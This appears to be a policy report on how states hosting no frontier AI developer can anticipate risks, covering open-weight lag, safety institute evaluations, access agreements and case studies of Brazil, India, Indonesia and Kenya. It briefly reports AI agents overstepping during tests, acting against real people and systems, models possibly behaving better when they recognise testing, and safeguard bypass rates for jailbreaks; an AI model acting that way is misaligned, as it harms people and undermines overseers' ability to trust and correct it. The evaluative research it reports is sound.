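# How governments without frontier AI developers can anticipate and regulate the risks of frontier models

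## Frontier models and the governments that host no developer

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting a contract, fixing a payroll program and answering a question about a child's fever. Companies in the United States and China build the leading models, and people in almost every country use them. Most governments are therefore responsible for the safety of citizens who rely on technology developed abroad. These governments want to know what a new model can do before it causes harm at home, and they want a way to make a foreign company act on that knowledge.

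### What counts as a frontier model, and who builds it

AI capabilities keep advancing, so any fixed threshold for what counts as a frontier model quickly becomes outdated, though some lawmakers have set one anyway. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition in California's Senate Bill 53, under which a frontier model is one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no numerical threshold.

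Capability is a better test than training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that training GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is below California's threshold. It puts Grok 3, from the American company xAI, well above the threshold at 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, yet Grok 3 scored 139 to GPT-5's 150 on Epoch's index of capabilities, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch's estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is roughly 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so a strict compute threshold would exclude one of China's leading models. Epoch labels the GPT-5 and Qwen figures speculative, which is another reason not to base a definition on them.

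The leading developers by capability in late 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all of them American. Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries.

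Models reach foreign users by three routes, and a government's options depend a good deal on which one is used. Most people use a model through an app such as ChatGPT, where they deal directly with the developer. A business that wants to build a model into its own product usually pays for a programming interface (an API). Its software sends each request to servers run by the developer or a cloud company and gets an answer back. OpenAI (2026) describes Brazilian companies using its technology in financial services, commerce and customer service, both through the API and in other ways. When a Brazilian company uses the API, the foreign company is the developer and the Brazilian company is the deployer, which a Brazilian regulator already knows how to find.

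The remaining route is to download a model, which is possible when its developer publishes its weights, the numbers set by training. Anyone with enough computing power can then run this open-weight model and alter it, including by removing the safeguards meant to stop it from giving harmful help. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, whereas a developer can close an account on its app or API. Open-weight models are also not far behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* records that in October 2026 the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier.

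### The kinds of risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute. Malfunctions include both loss of control and unreliability. A government that gets its models from abroad would benefit from treating the two separately, because it can test for unreliability at home but can hardly test for loss of control without the developer's help.

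One risk is that people misuse frontier models. A criminal group could ask a model to find an unknown flaw in a bank's payment software and write code that exploits it. Someone with a little laboratory training could ask for help with steps in growing a dangerous pathogen that they could not have managed alone. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but this protects a country only as long as the refusals hold, which may not be long for an open-weight model.

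The risk of losing human control mainly concerns AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. The fear is that operators could be unable to correct, interrupt or shut down such a system. Some early evidence of agents overstepping appeared in July 2026. Schwab and colleagues recount that the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts that month of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. Overstepping in a test falls far short of escaping human control, but these agents acted against people and systems that were not part of the tests.

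Frontier models can cause harm through ordinary errors, without malicious use or advanced capabilities. A clinic's chatbot could give a mother the wrong dose of a medicine in Swahili when it would have answered the same question correctly in English. Models have improved in languages other than English. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) points to rising scores on a benchmark that poses the same knowledge questions in fourteen languages, including Hindi, Indonesian, Portuguese and Swahili. But exam questions in carefully written Swahili differ from what patients type, and a developer has less reason than a Kenyan health ministry to check whether models handle patients' questions as well.

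Depending on foreign models is a risk for a government even when the models work perfectly. If a tax office builds its helpline on one company's API and the company then triples the price, retires the model or loses permission to sell it abroad, the office may have few alternatives. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

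These risks differ in how much harm they have done so far. The World Internet Conference judges that criminal misuse, false information and failures in critical systems have already caused real damage, but that nobody yet understands well what would trigger a catastrophe. It recommends responding quickly to harms that are frequent and fast, and testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where harms may be widespread and hard to reverse. This advice is sensible, but it requires governments to do the most before deployment, when a country without a developer has the least access.

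### What a non-frontier state is

A non-frontier state is a country that hosts no developer of frontier models, regardless of its wealth or other AI industry. Frontier states, which host at least one, are for now mainly the United States and China.

Some countries are hard to classify. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American parent company, and Epoch AI lists its Gemini models under both the United Kingdom and the United States. Schwab and colleagues count the United Kingdom among the jurisdictions without a frontier developer. They also include France and Canada, because Mistral AI and Cohere, the best-known model builders in those countries, fall below the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. France had no frontier developer by capability either, at least as of 2025. Mistral Medium 3 scored 135 on Epoch's index in May of that year, a month after OpenAI's o3 scored 147.

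A non-frontier state can have an AI industry. In India, Sarvam AI, Gnani AI and the public project BharatGen all build models with support from a government programme, the IndiaAI Mission, but none of them is at the frontier. Europe is in a similar position on a larger scale. By one count from Epoch AI, developers in the European Union have produced 45 large-scale models and those in the United Kingdom 42. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* advises developing economies to adapt affordable, task-specific "small AI" to local languages and needs, and to leave frontier models alone. A government that followed this advice could build a successful AI industry and remain a non-frontier state.

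The governments that host no leading developer include those of rich countries such as Canada and Australia, so the group is not the same as the Global South, the usual collective name for the countries of Africa, Latin America and developing Asia. China, which many people count in the Global South, hosts several leading developers. Heavy use of AI is also a poor guide to whether a country hosts a developer. Microsoft estimates, from its own usage data corrected for market share and internet access, that 70.1% of people aged 15 to 64 in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, the highest share in the world. Singapore was second at 63.4%, and the United States was twenty-first.

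The closest term is "AI middle power", but writers disagree about what it covers. A narrower usage limited it to the most advanced economies outside the United States and China, which would exclude Kenya. Schwab and colleagues drop the wealth requirement and apply the term to any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer and carries some weight through its market, its regional influence or its rule-making. By that definition, every AI middle power is a non-frontier state, but a small country with a minor market and no AI rules that others copy is a non-frontier state without being an AI middle power. Indonesia is not in their sample of twenty jurisdictions, but they chose the sample partly by region and by the languages their team could read, so its absence is little evidence of whether it qualifies.

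| Country | Hosts a frontier developer | Global South | In the sample of Schwab and colleagues | AI use at ages 15–64, early 2026, from Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | No | No | 31.3% |
| China | Yes | Often counted | No | 16.4% |
| Australia | No | No | Yes | 39.5% |
| Canada | No | No | Yes | 37.3% |
| Brazil | No | Yes | Yes | 19.1% |
| India | No | Yes | Yes | 17.6% |
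| Indonesia | No | Yes | No | 14.1% |
| Kenya | No | Yes | Yes | 8.7% |

### The central difficulty

A state that hosts no frontier developer cannot inspect a model while a company is building it or order the company to stop, even though its banks, elections and citizens are exposed to the model's risks.

Training fixes most of what a model can do, and every product built on the model inherits those capabilities. They are hard to detect by examining any single product. An official who examines a bank's customer-service chatbot learns how it handles questions about overdrafts, but almost nothing about whether the underlying model can write an exploit for the bank's own software. Schwab and colleagues note that whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, which the developer controls, but the images can appear wherever people can use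 the model.

It is a slight overstatement to say that a government without a frontier developer must govern models built elsewhere "by companies it cannot license or tax", because a company's local branch is subject to local law. OpenAI, for example, opened commercial operations in São Paulo in August 2026. But the São Paulo team is there to work with customers, so a Brazilian court that summoned its staff would be questioning people some way removed from the decisions that set a model's capabilities.

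Besides being distant from the developer, many governments could not do much with better access if they had it. The World Internet Conference assessed the readiness of 24 countries from public information up to August 2026. Most had ministries and committees in place but were weaker at technical evaluation and checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. A government can fix that weakness regardless of what a foreign company allows.

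### Brazil, India, Indonesia and Kenya

These four countries are all in this position, but they differ in almost everything that might help them cope with it. Two are among the world's largest markets for AI products, while a developer could leave one of the others with little loss. Brazil and Kenya have chosen comprehensive bills, India guidelines, and Indonesia a presidential regulation. Comparing India with Kenya can show whether a measure that works for India depends on India's size.

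Brazil's influence comes from demand. According to OpenAI's figures of August 2026, it is one of ChatGPT's three largest markets by weekly users, with about 215 million messages a day, and has the second-highest number of developers building on OpenAI's API. Those developers matter to a regulator because they put a foreign model into Brazilian products. Work accounts for 35% of the messages from individual accounts in Brazil, compared with 30% worldwide.

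India had more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users by February 2026, second only to the United States, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI's Second-Largest Market* (2026). Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. Basu (2026) reports in *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low* that 3.5% of Indian firms pay for AI software, compared with 23.1% of American ones. India has its own model builders and a public pool of more than 38,000 AI chips, which researchers and start-ups can rent at ₹65 an hour, according to ISPP's *India's AI Push* (2026). The pool is large by most countries' standards but small by those of the frontier. For comparison, Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip. Private capacity in India is growing too. In February 2026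 OpenAI (2026) agreed to become the first customer of a Tata group data-centre business, starting at 100 megawatts, so that its most advanced models can run inside India, although the company will still be based in California.

Indonesia has the fourth-largest population in the world. Microsoft estimated that 14.1% of working-age people there used AI in early 2026, up from 11.7% in the first half of 2025. Even that modest rate amounts to tens of millions of users. Indonesia is a useful check on the other three because its potential market is very large, but it is not already one of OpenAI's biggest markets, as Brazil and India are.

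Kenya is the smallest of the four economies, and nobody knows with much confidence how many Kenyans use AI. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) compares a survey in which 97.5% of online adults had used at least one AI tool in the past month, the highest rate in the world, with Microsoft's estimate of 8.7%. The survey leaves out everyone who is offline, while Microsoft divides by the whole working-age population, so AI may be close to universal among connected Kenyans and still rare in the country as a whole. The government has so far published little about computing power beyond an ambition. Its March 2025 strategy calls for at least KSh152 billion by 2030, half of it for digital infrastructure, according to Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office with Ksh.5M fine*.

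## How a government can see risks coming without a laboratory

A government anticipates a risk when it learns of a dangerous capability early enough to act. It does not need to predict the year in which AI will be able to shut down a power grid. A weather office can likewise warn a coast about a cyclone that has already formed without predicting how many storms the next season will bring. But the government does need to learn of the capability before it causes harm. A register of hospitals that lost their records to AI-written malware may protect other hospitals, but it comes too late for those listed.

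Whether a warning comes early enough also depends on how quickly the recipient can act. A warning that a new model can find holes in payment software may be early enough for a bank that patches its systems within a week but not for a ministry that needs a year to replace an old server. Waiting for certainty leaves even less time. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in July 2026 that policymakers need evidence to govern AI but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear (United Nations, 2026). Governments therefore have to prepare using partial evidence, and those without a domestic developer get most of it from others.

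### What anyone can read

The company that built a model usually gives the first detailed account of it. When they release a model, most leading developers publish a system card that describes what it can do, how they tested it and what safeguards they added. Many also have a safety framework, a standing policy that lists the capabilities they consider dangerous and the precautions they promise to take once a model has them. System cards are more specific, but an official can learn from a few frameworks what to look for long before a particular model appears.

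Developers write both documents about their own products. UN News (2026), in an article on the panel's findings, notes that AI companies also conduct many of the safety assessments. A company that assesses its own model can mislead without publishing a false number. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model V4 Pro in April 2026, the benchmarks in its technical report put the model about level with American models that were two months old. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then ran nine benchmarks from a set it had fixed beforehand and found V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

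The choice of tests explains most of the difference. On a public benchmark for fixing software bugs, V4 Pro scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On an unpublished benchmark for rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI also reran one of DeepSeek's own benchmarks and got the same result as the company. DeepSeek wanted its model to look strong, whereas a company reporting on whether its model can help make a bioweapon would be tempted to make it look weak. Outsiders would have more trouble catching this, because fewer of them can run such a test.

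Foreign safety institutes correct some of this bias, and they now work quickly. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, 22 days after its release in June 2026. On 16 July, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and promised to make it open-weight by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint work by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), appeared on 23 July. An official in Jakarta could therefore read an assessment by two expert teams four days before the weights were due.

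The two institutes had Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network of about twenty machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly twenty hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. However, it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. They also gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The leading models took over the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

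Testing Kimi K3 quickly meant testing it less thoroughly. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited what the institutes could run, and their overall cyber score for the model rests only on the 41 browser flaws. Institutes also test for what worries their own governments, and neither of these two has much reason to find out how well a model writes scam messages in Indonesian. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China in AI and would like Chinese models to be well behind, so the British results are a useful check on CAISI's.

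Two international panels work more slowly but cover more ground. The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in 2026. According to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, the report should acknowledge where experts disagree and why, and a panel of 30 countries advises the chair, along with representatives of the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The countries on the panel were invited to the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which Brazil, India, Indonesia and Kenya attended. A yearly report is too slow to warn governments about a model released last week, but it is more useful for judging whether an alarming claim in a system card has solid research behind it.

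The UN panel has 40 members from every region, who serve in a personal capacity. It published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, and shorter thematic briefs are to follow changes in the technology. A government that distrusts assessments from Washington or London will probably find the UN panel the easiest source to cite at home. But Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa, so agreement between the two panels is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups.

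Intelligence agencies occasionally warn the public as well. In April 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was close. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Such warnings are free and come early, but governments outside the alliance have to take the underlying evidence on trust.

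Incident databases provide warning later than the other sources do. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or failure leads to consequences such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights or lost property. That definition covers only events that have already caused harm, so it excludes near misses. The records also depend on what victims and the press report. A bank that has lost money to AI-assisted fraud would often prefer to keep quiet, and the press covers some countries much more thoroughly than others. Still, harm in one country can serve as a warning to another. If criminals in Singapore start cloning the voices of company directors, a Kenyan bank that hears of it can change how it approves large transfers before anyone tries the same fraud in Nairobi.

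### What a government can test for itself

Once a model is on sale, any government can run its own tests, and the computing bill is small. UK AISI reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that one full attempt at the same simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Chrome test comes from Carnegie Mellon University and is public. But a country may lack people who can build a realistic network for a model to attack, or who can tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked skill or because the tester set it up badly.

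Safeguards are a further obstacle to testing closed models. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off to measure the most the models could do, but an ordinary customer gets the models with the safeguards on. If a Kenyan tester asks a closed model for an exploit and it refuses, the tester learns that the safeguard worked that time, but not whether the model could have written the exploit. Testing without the safeguards requires an agreement with the developer.

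Open-weight models are easier to test. V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's tasks, but the testers repeated their requests until it complied. A government can therefore measure the full capabilities of an open-weight model, in its own languages and against copies of its own systems, which no foreign institute is likely to do for it. However, it can do this only after the model is released, and its results can also be biased, because a ministry that has just signed a contract with a developer, or hopes to host the developer's next data centre, has reasons not to test thoroughly.

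### Open-weight models as a delayed preview

Closed models normally reach a given level of skill first, with their developers' safeguards in place. An open-weight model reaches the same level some months later, without any lasting safeguards. Published tests of today's closed models are therefore a fair guide to what criminals will be able to run on their own machines after that interval. UK AISI treats this interval as time for defenders to prepare. Once the open-weight model is released, a government without a developer can examine the capability for itself, at the same time as everyone else.

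*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent measurement of the lag between closed and open-weight models, dated 3 December 2026. For each open-weight model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when its weights became public. The scores come from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that makes them comparable over time. The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. The 64-day figure is more useful for planning because it measures how long after the closed model anyone could download an equal.

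Other measurements give longer lags. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. It rises to six on a stricter test, which requires the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the leading model's. Epoch thinks its estimate may still be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot tune a model to. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, supports this. It combined 17 benchmarks and found a lag of roughly four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones.

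CAISI's eight months for V4 Pro fits that pattern, because its tests included private ones. Its method comes from the design of school exams. Each model *i* has an ability θ<sub>i</sub>, each task *j* has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and the model solves the task with probability

p<sub>ij</sub> = σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, which puts every model on one scale. V4 Pro came out at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times better.

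All of these figures average over many skills, but a government worried about its banks wants the lag for cyberattacks. In July 2026 UK AISI put that lag at four to seven months. It tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on attacking simulated networks. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the networks. UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

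Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out by mid-September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, describe it as strong at building complete exploits without human help, as Claude Mythos Preview had been about five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which makes Mythos and competes with Z.ai. Epoch AI, which sells neither model, puts GLM-5.3's lag at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Its figure is a little higher partly because Epoch AI counts back from October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), when GLM-5.3 had been out for at least a month.

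*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published by Mozilla, which favours open models, gives an estimate in the same range. It uses data from the evaluator METR and puts the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task that a model can complete.

### How much time the lag gives

The following case is hypothetical. A country's cyber agency hears, one month before a closed model comes out, that the model can break into the software behind the country's mobile payments. Call the advance notice W, in months. An open-weight model with the same ability follows L months after the closed one. The banks need P months to repair or replace the software, and they start on the day the notice arrives. They have W + L months before anyone can download the capability, so their margin is

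W + L − P.

If W is 1, L is 6 and P is 9, the margin is 1 + 6 − 9 = −2. The banks finish two months too late, and during those two months any criminal group with enough computing power can use the capability against them.

The result depends heavily on which measurement of the lag the agency believes. This table keeps W at 1 and P at 9.

| Source of the lag | What it measures | Lag (L), months | Margin, months |
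|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, November 2026 | General ability, at release | 2 | −6 |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | General ability | 4, or 6 on the stricter test | −4, or −2 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 | −4 to −1 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 | −2 to −1 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability, some private tests | 8 | 0 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, private tests only | 8 to 10 | 0 to +2 |

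The cyber rows are the relevant ones for payment software, and both are negative throughout.

No government in this position has much control over L. It can try to lengthen W through pre-deployment access or joint tests. A country that relies on system cards has a W of zero, which lowers the margin from −2 to −3. The government has the most control over P. If the banks could do the work in six months, the margin would be +1 with no help from any developer. Much of that work can also start before there is a warning. For example, a bank can shorten P, even for threats that nobody has yet described, by keeping a full list of the software it runs and being able to update that software within days.

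### Where the calculation can fail

The formula assumes that the country is safe until the open-weight model appears. If criminals can get the closed model to help them sooner, the margin shrinks to W − P, or −8 in the example. How likely this is depends on the closed model's safeguards. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never got past those of the Claude models. The Claude result is encouraging, but Anthropic was testing its own product, and a determined attacker will try more than simple techniques. As well as using safeguards, Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Countries that use the same software also benefit, provided somebody installs the fixes.

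The lag could also shrink. In cyber it seems to have done so already, from six to ten months through most of 2025 to four to seven months in mid-2026, according to UK AISI. The lag in general ability shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's average rose slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. The LessWrong analysis found the smallest gap in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek's R1, but Raschka puts R1's lag at 130 days, about twice that of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Because these measurements differ so much, a cautious agency would plan for the short end of the range. The lag also depends on the decisions of a few companies. If they stopped publishing weights, the public would lose the preview, though criminals would also lose their free copy.

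The most serious weakness is that the calculation cannot begin until somebody has noticed the capability. UK AISI states that its cyber results support no conclusions about other capabilities, so a health ministry worried about pathogens cannot assume the same four to seven months. Even within cyber, experts keep finding new uses for models that are already public. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026. Six weeks later, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers reported that the same model could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks when the fixes were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and even people who install every update on the day it arrives would have been exposed.

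### The Reserve Bank of India's warning

India's central bank considers frontier models a risk to the financial system. The Reserve Bank of India's *Regulatory Initiatives in the Financial Sector* (2026), a chapter of its Financial Stability Report of 30 June, describes these models as "mainly operational risk" for financial institutions because the models automate cyberattacks. Operational risk is the risk of losses from failed systems, human error or outside events such as fraud. The bank expects service disruptions, financial losses, leaks of confidential data and a loss of customer confidence. It adds that the risk may become systemic where institutions share vulnerabilities or depend on a few service providers.

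The operational risk label lets a supervisor ask banks about frontier models straight away, without an AI law, because banks already have staff, reporting lines and capital set aside for such risks. The label fits less well when many banks use software with the same flaw, since a bank can plan for its own outage much more easily than for one that hits its competitors and its payment network at the same time. Only one sentence of the warning covers this systemic risk, but it may be the more important part.

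The Reserve Bank of India's *RBI releases the Financial Stability Report, June 2026* (2026) explains that the report reflects the collective assessment of a sub-committee of the Financial Stability and Development Council, not the bank's view alone. Outlook Money adds that respondents to a survey in the report saw AI-enabled cyberattacks as the leading near-term risk, in a country where customers make about 79% of their transactions digitally.

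The warning is only half complete as anticipation, because it names no model, capability or threshold at which a bank should act. It does offer a plan to shorten P. An inter-ministerial group has been working since August 2025 on a cybersecurity strategy for the whole financial sector, and its draft was at an advanced stage by June 2026. The strategy is meant to cover common security standards, incident reporting and outside suppliers, and the Reserve Bank wants it to address frontier AI as well. Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026), a column by Lalitagauri Kulkarni, argues that India also needs institutions that can assess the models themselves and decide when they are safe enough for Indian conditions.

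The Reserve Bank's worry about shared systems applies equally to the other three countries. Most Brazilians use Pix, an instant-payment system run by the central bank. Indonesia has a national standard for QR-code payments, and M-Pesa carries most of Kenya's mobile money. A flaw in any of these could affect much of the population at once. Each country's central bank oversees its payment systems and can, without waiting for disclosures from foreign developers, ask the operators how many months they would need to fix such a flaw.

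## Access to evaluations, from reading results to running tests

How much warning a government gets about a new model depends on who may test it, how early and how closely. Most governments can only read the system card on release day and learn what the developer chose to measure. A safety institute that gets the model three weeks earlier can run its own tests while the developer still has time to fix the problems they reveal.

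### Five levels of access

| Level | What it can establish | What it cannot establish | Who has it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading published results | What other testers found | Anything they did not test, such as how the model behaves in Indonesian | Everyone |
| Querying a released model | How the model behaves for ordinary users, in any language | What a closed model could do without its safeguards | Anyone who can open an account or run an open-weight model |
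| Joining a joint test | How languages compare under one method | How the model behaves outside the shared tasks | The ten members of an international network of institutes |
| Testing before release | Which dangerous capabilities a model has, while the developer can still act | How the model will behave after later updates | Governments and evaluators that the developer admits, chiefly American and British |
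| Examining internals | What the model can do once a tester removes its safeguards, and something of how it reaches its answers | How people will use it | For closed models, the developer and anyone it admits; for open-weight models, anyone |

These levels of access don't always build on one another. A university laboratory in Bengaluru can study the numbers inside GLM-5.3 as it answers, because the model is open-weight, but not those inside a Claude model. Even an institute with early access to a closed model may see only its inputs and outputs.

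Access to only a model's inputs and outputs is insufficient for many rigorous audits, according to earlier research cited in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). For example, a model might recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, and a tester who reads only its answers would have trouble noticing. Methods for detecting this by examining the model's internals exist but are far from reliable.

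Even ordinary querying depends on the developer's goodwill. Developers monitor for misuse, and a tester who tries to get malware out of a model can look like a criminal and lose their account. Many academic testers also rely on free credits from the companies whose models they test. Adan and colleagues reviewed the published terms of these programmes and found that none renews automatically. OpenAI does not disclose how long its research access lasts, and none of the commercial programmes discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. A ministry that pays for its own queries does not need free credits but still has to accept the developer's usage policy.

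A government could copy AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, into an access agreement. The AI Evaluator Forum last updated it in December 2025. Under AEF-1, evaluators should at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally have access to its internals. They should also have enough time, enough computing power to repeat and refine their tests, and freedom to choose their methods and how they present the results.

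### Who tests before release

In both the United States and Britain, testing before release requires the developer's consent. The American arrangement comes from an executive order of 2 June 2026, which called for a voluntary framework. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) notes that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

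Under the order, federal agencies first measure the cyber capabilities of AI models in a classified process. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model is covered. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains that the developer may also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which it can choose together with the government. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that rules out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence.

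A foreign government that became a trusted partner would still see the model after Washington did. Other governments can learn little from the White House's voluntary testing framework as it stands. The White House finalised it on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the metrics or the date on which companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes the tests as tests of hacking ability, so a health ministry worried about wrong drug doses in Swahili would gain nothing from them even if the results were public.

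The American institute, CAISI, has changed too. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Foreign readers of its assessments, who already had to allow for American interests, now also have to allow for those of the White House.

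Britain's access proved fragile. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until the United States had reviewed them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the reason was that they are American companies. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) adds that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. Anthropic then limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

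The US government reversed the request within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays a report of 11 October that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. But UK AISI, one of the world's most experienced testers, had still lost early access to a major model because of one request from a foreign government. A newer institute in a country such as Brazil or Indonesia could hardly expect more secure access.

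The European Union offers a more hopeful precedent. On 1 June 2026 the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The agreement came after the model's launch in April, too late for testing before release, but more than three months before GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with comparable skill at building exploits, became publicly available. A jurisdiction with no frontier developer can evidently negotiate some access, although few have a market as large as Europe's.

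Private evaluators are the other group with early access, and there will soon be more of them. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits. The listed commitments also do not include publishing the auditor's findings. An auditor has some reason to be lenient with the company that chose it, and a government that never sees the audit cannot judge whether the auditor was lenient.

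### The international network of institutes

A government that cannot get early access alone might hope to share in other governments' testing. The main body for this is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records that the members adopted the new name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain also took over as coordinator.

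Not all members have the same aims for the Network. Britain presents it as a way to build public trust in AI. The American institute adds that it takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026).

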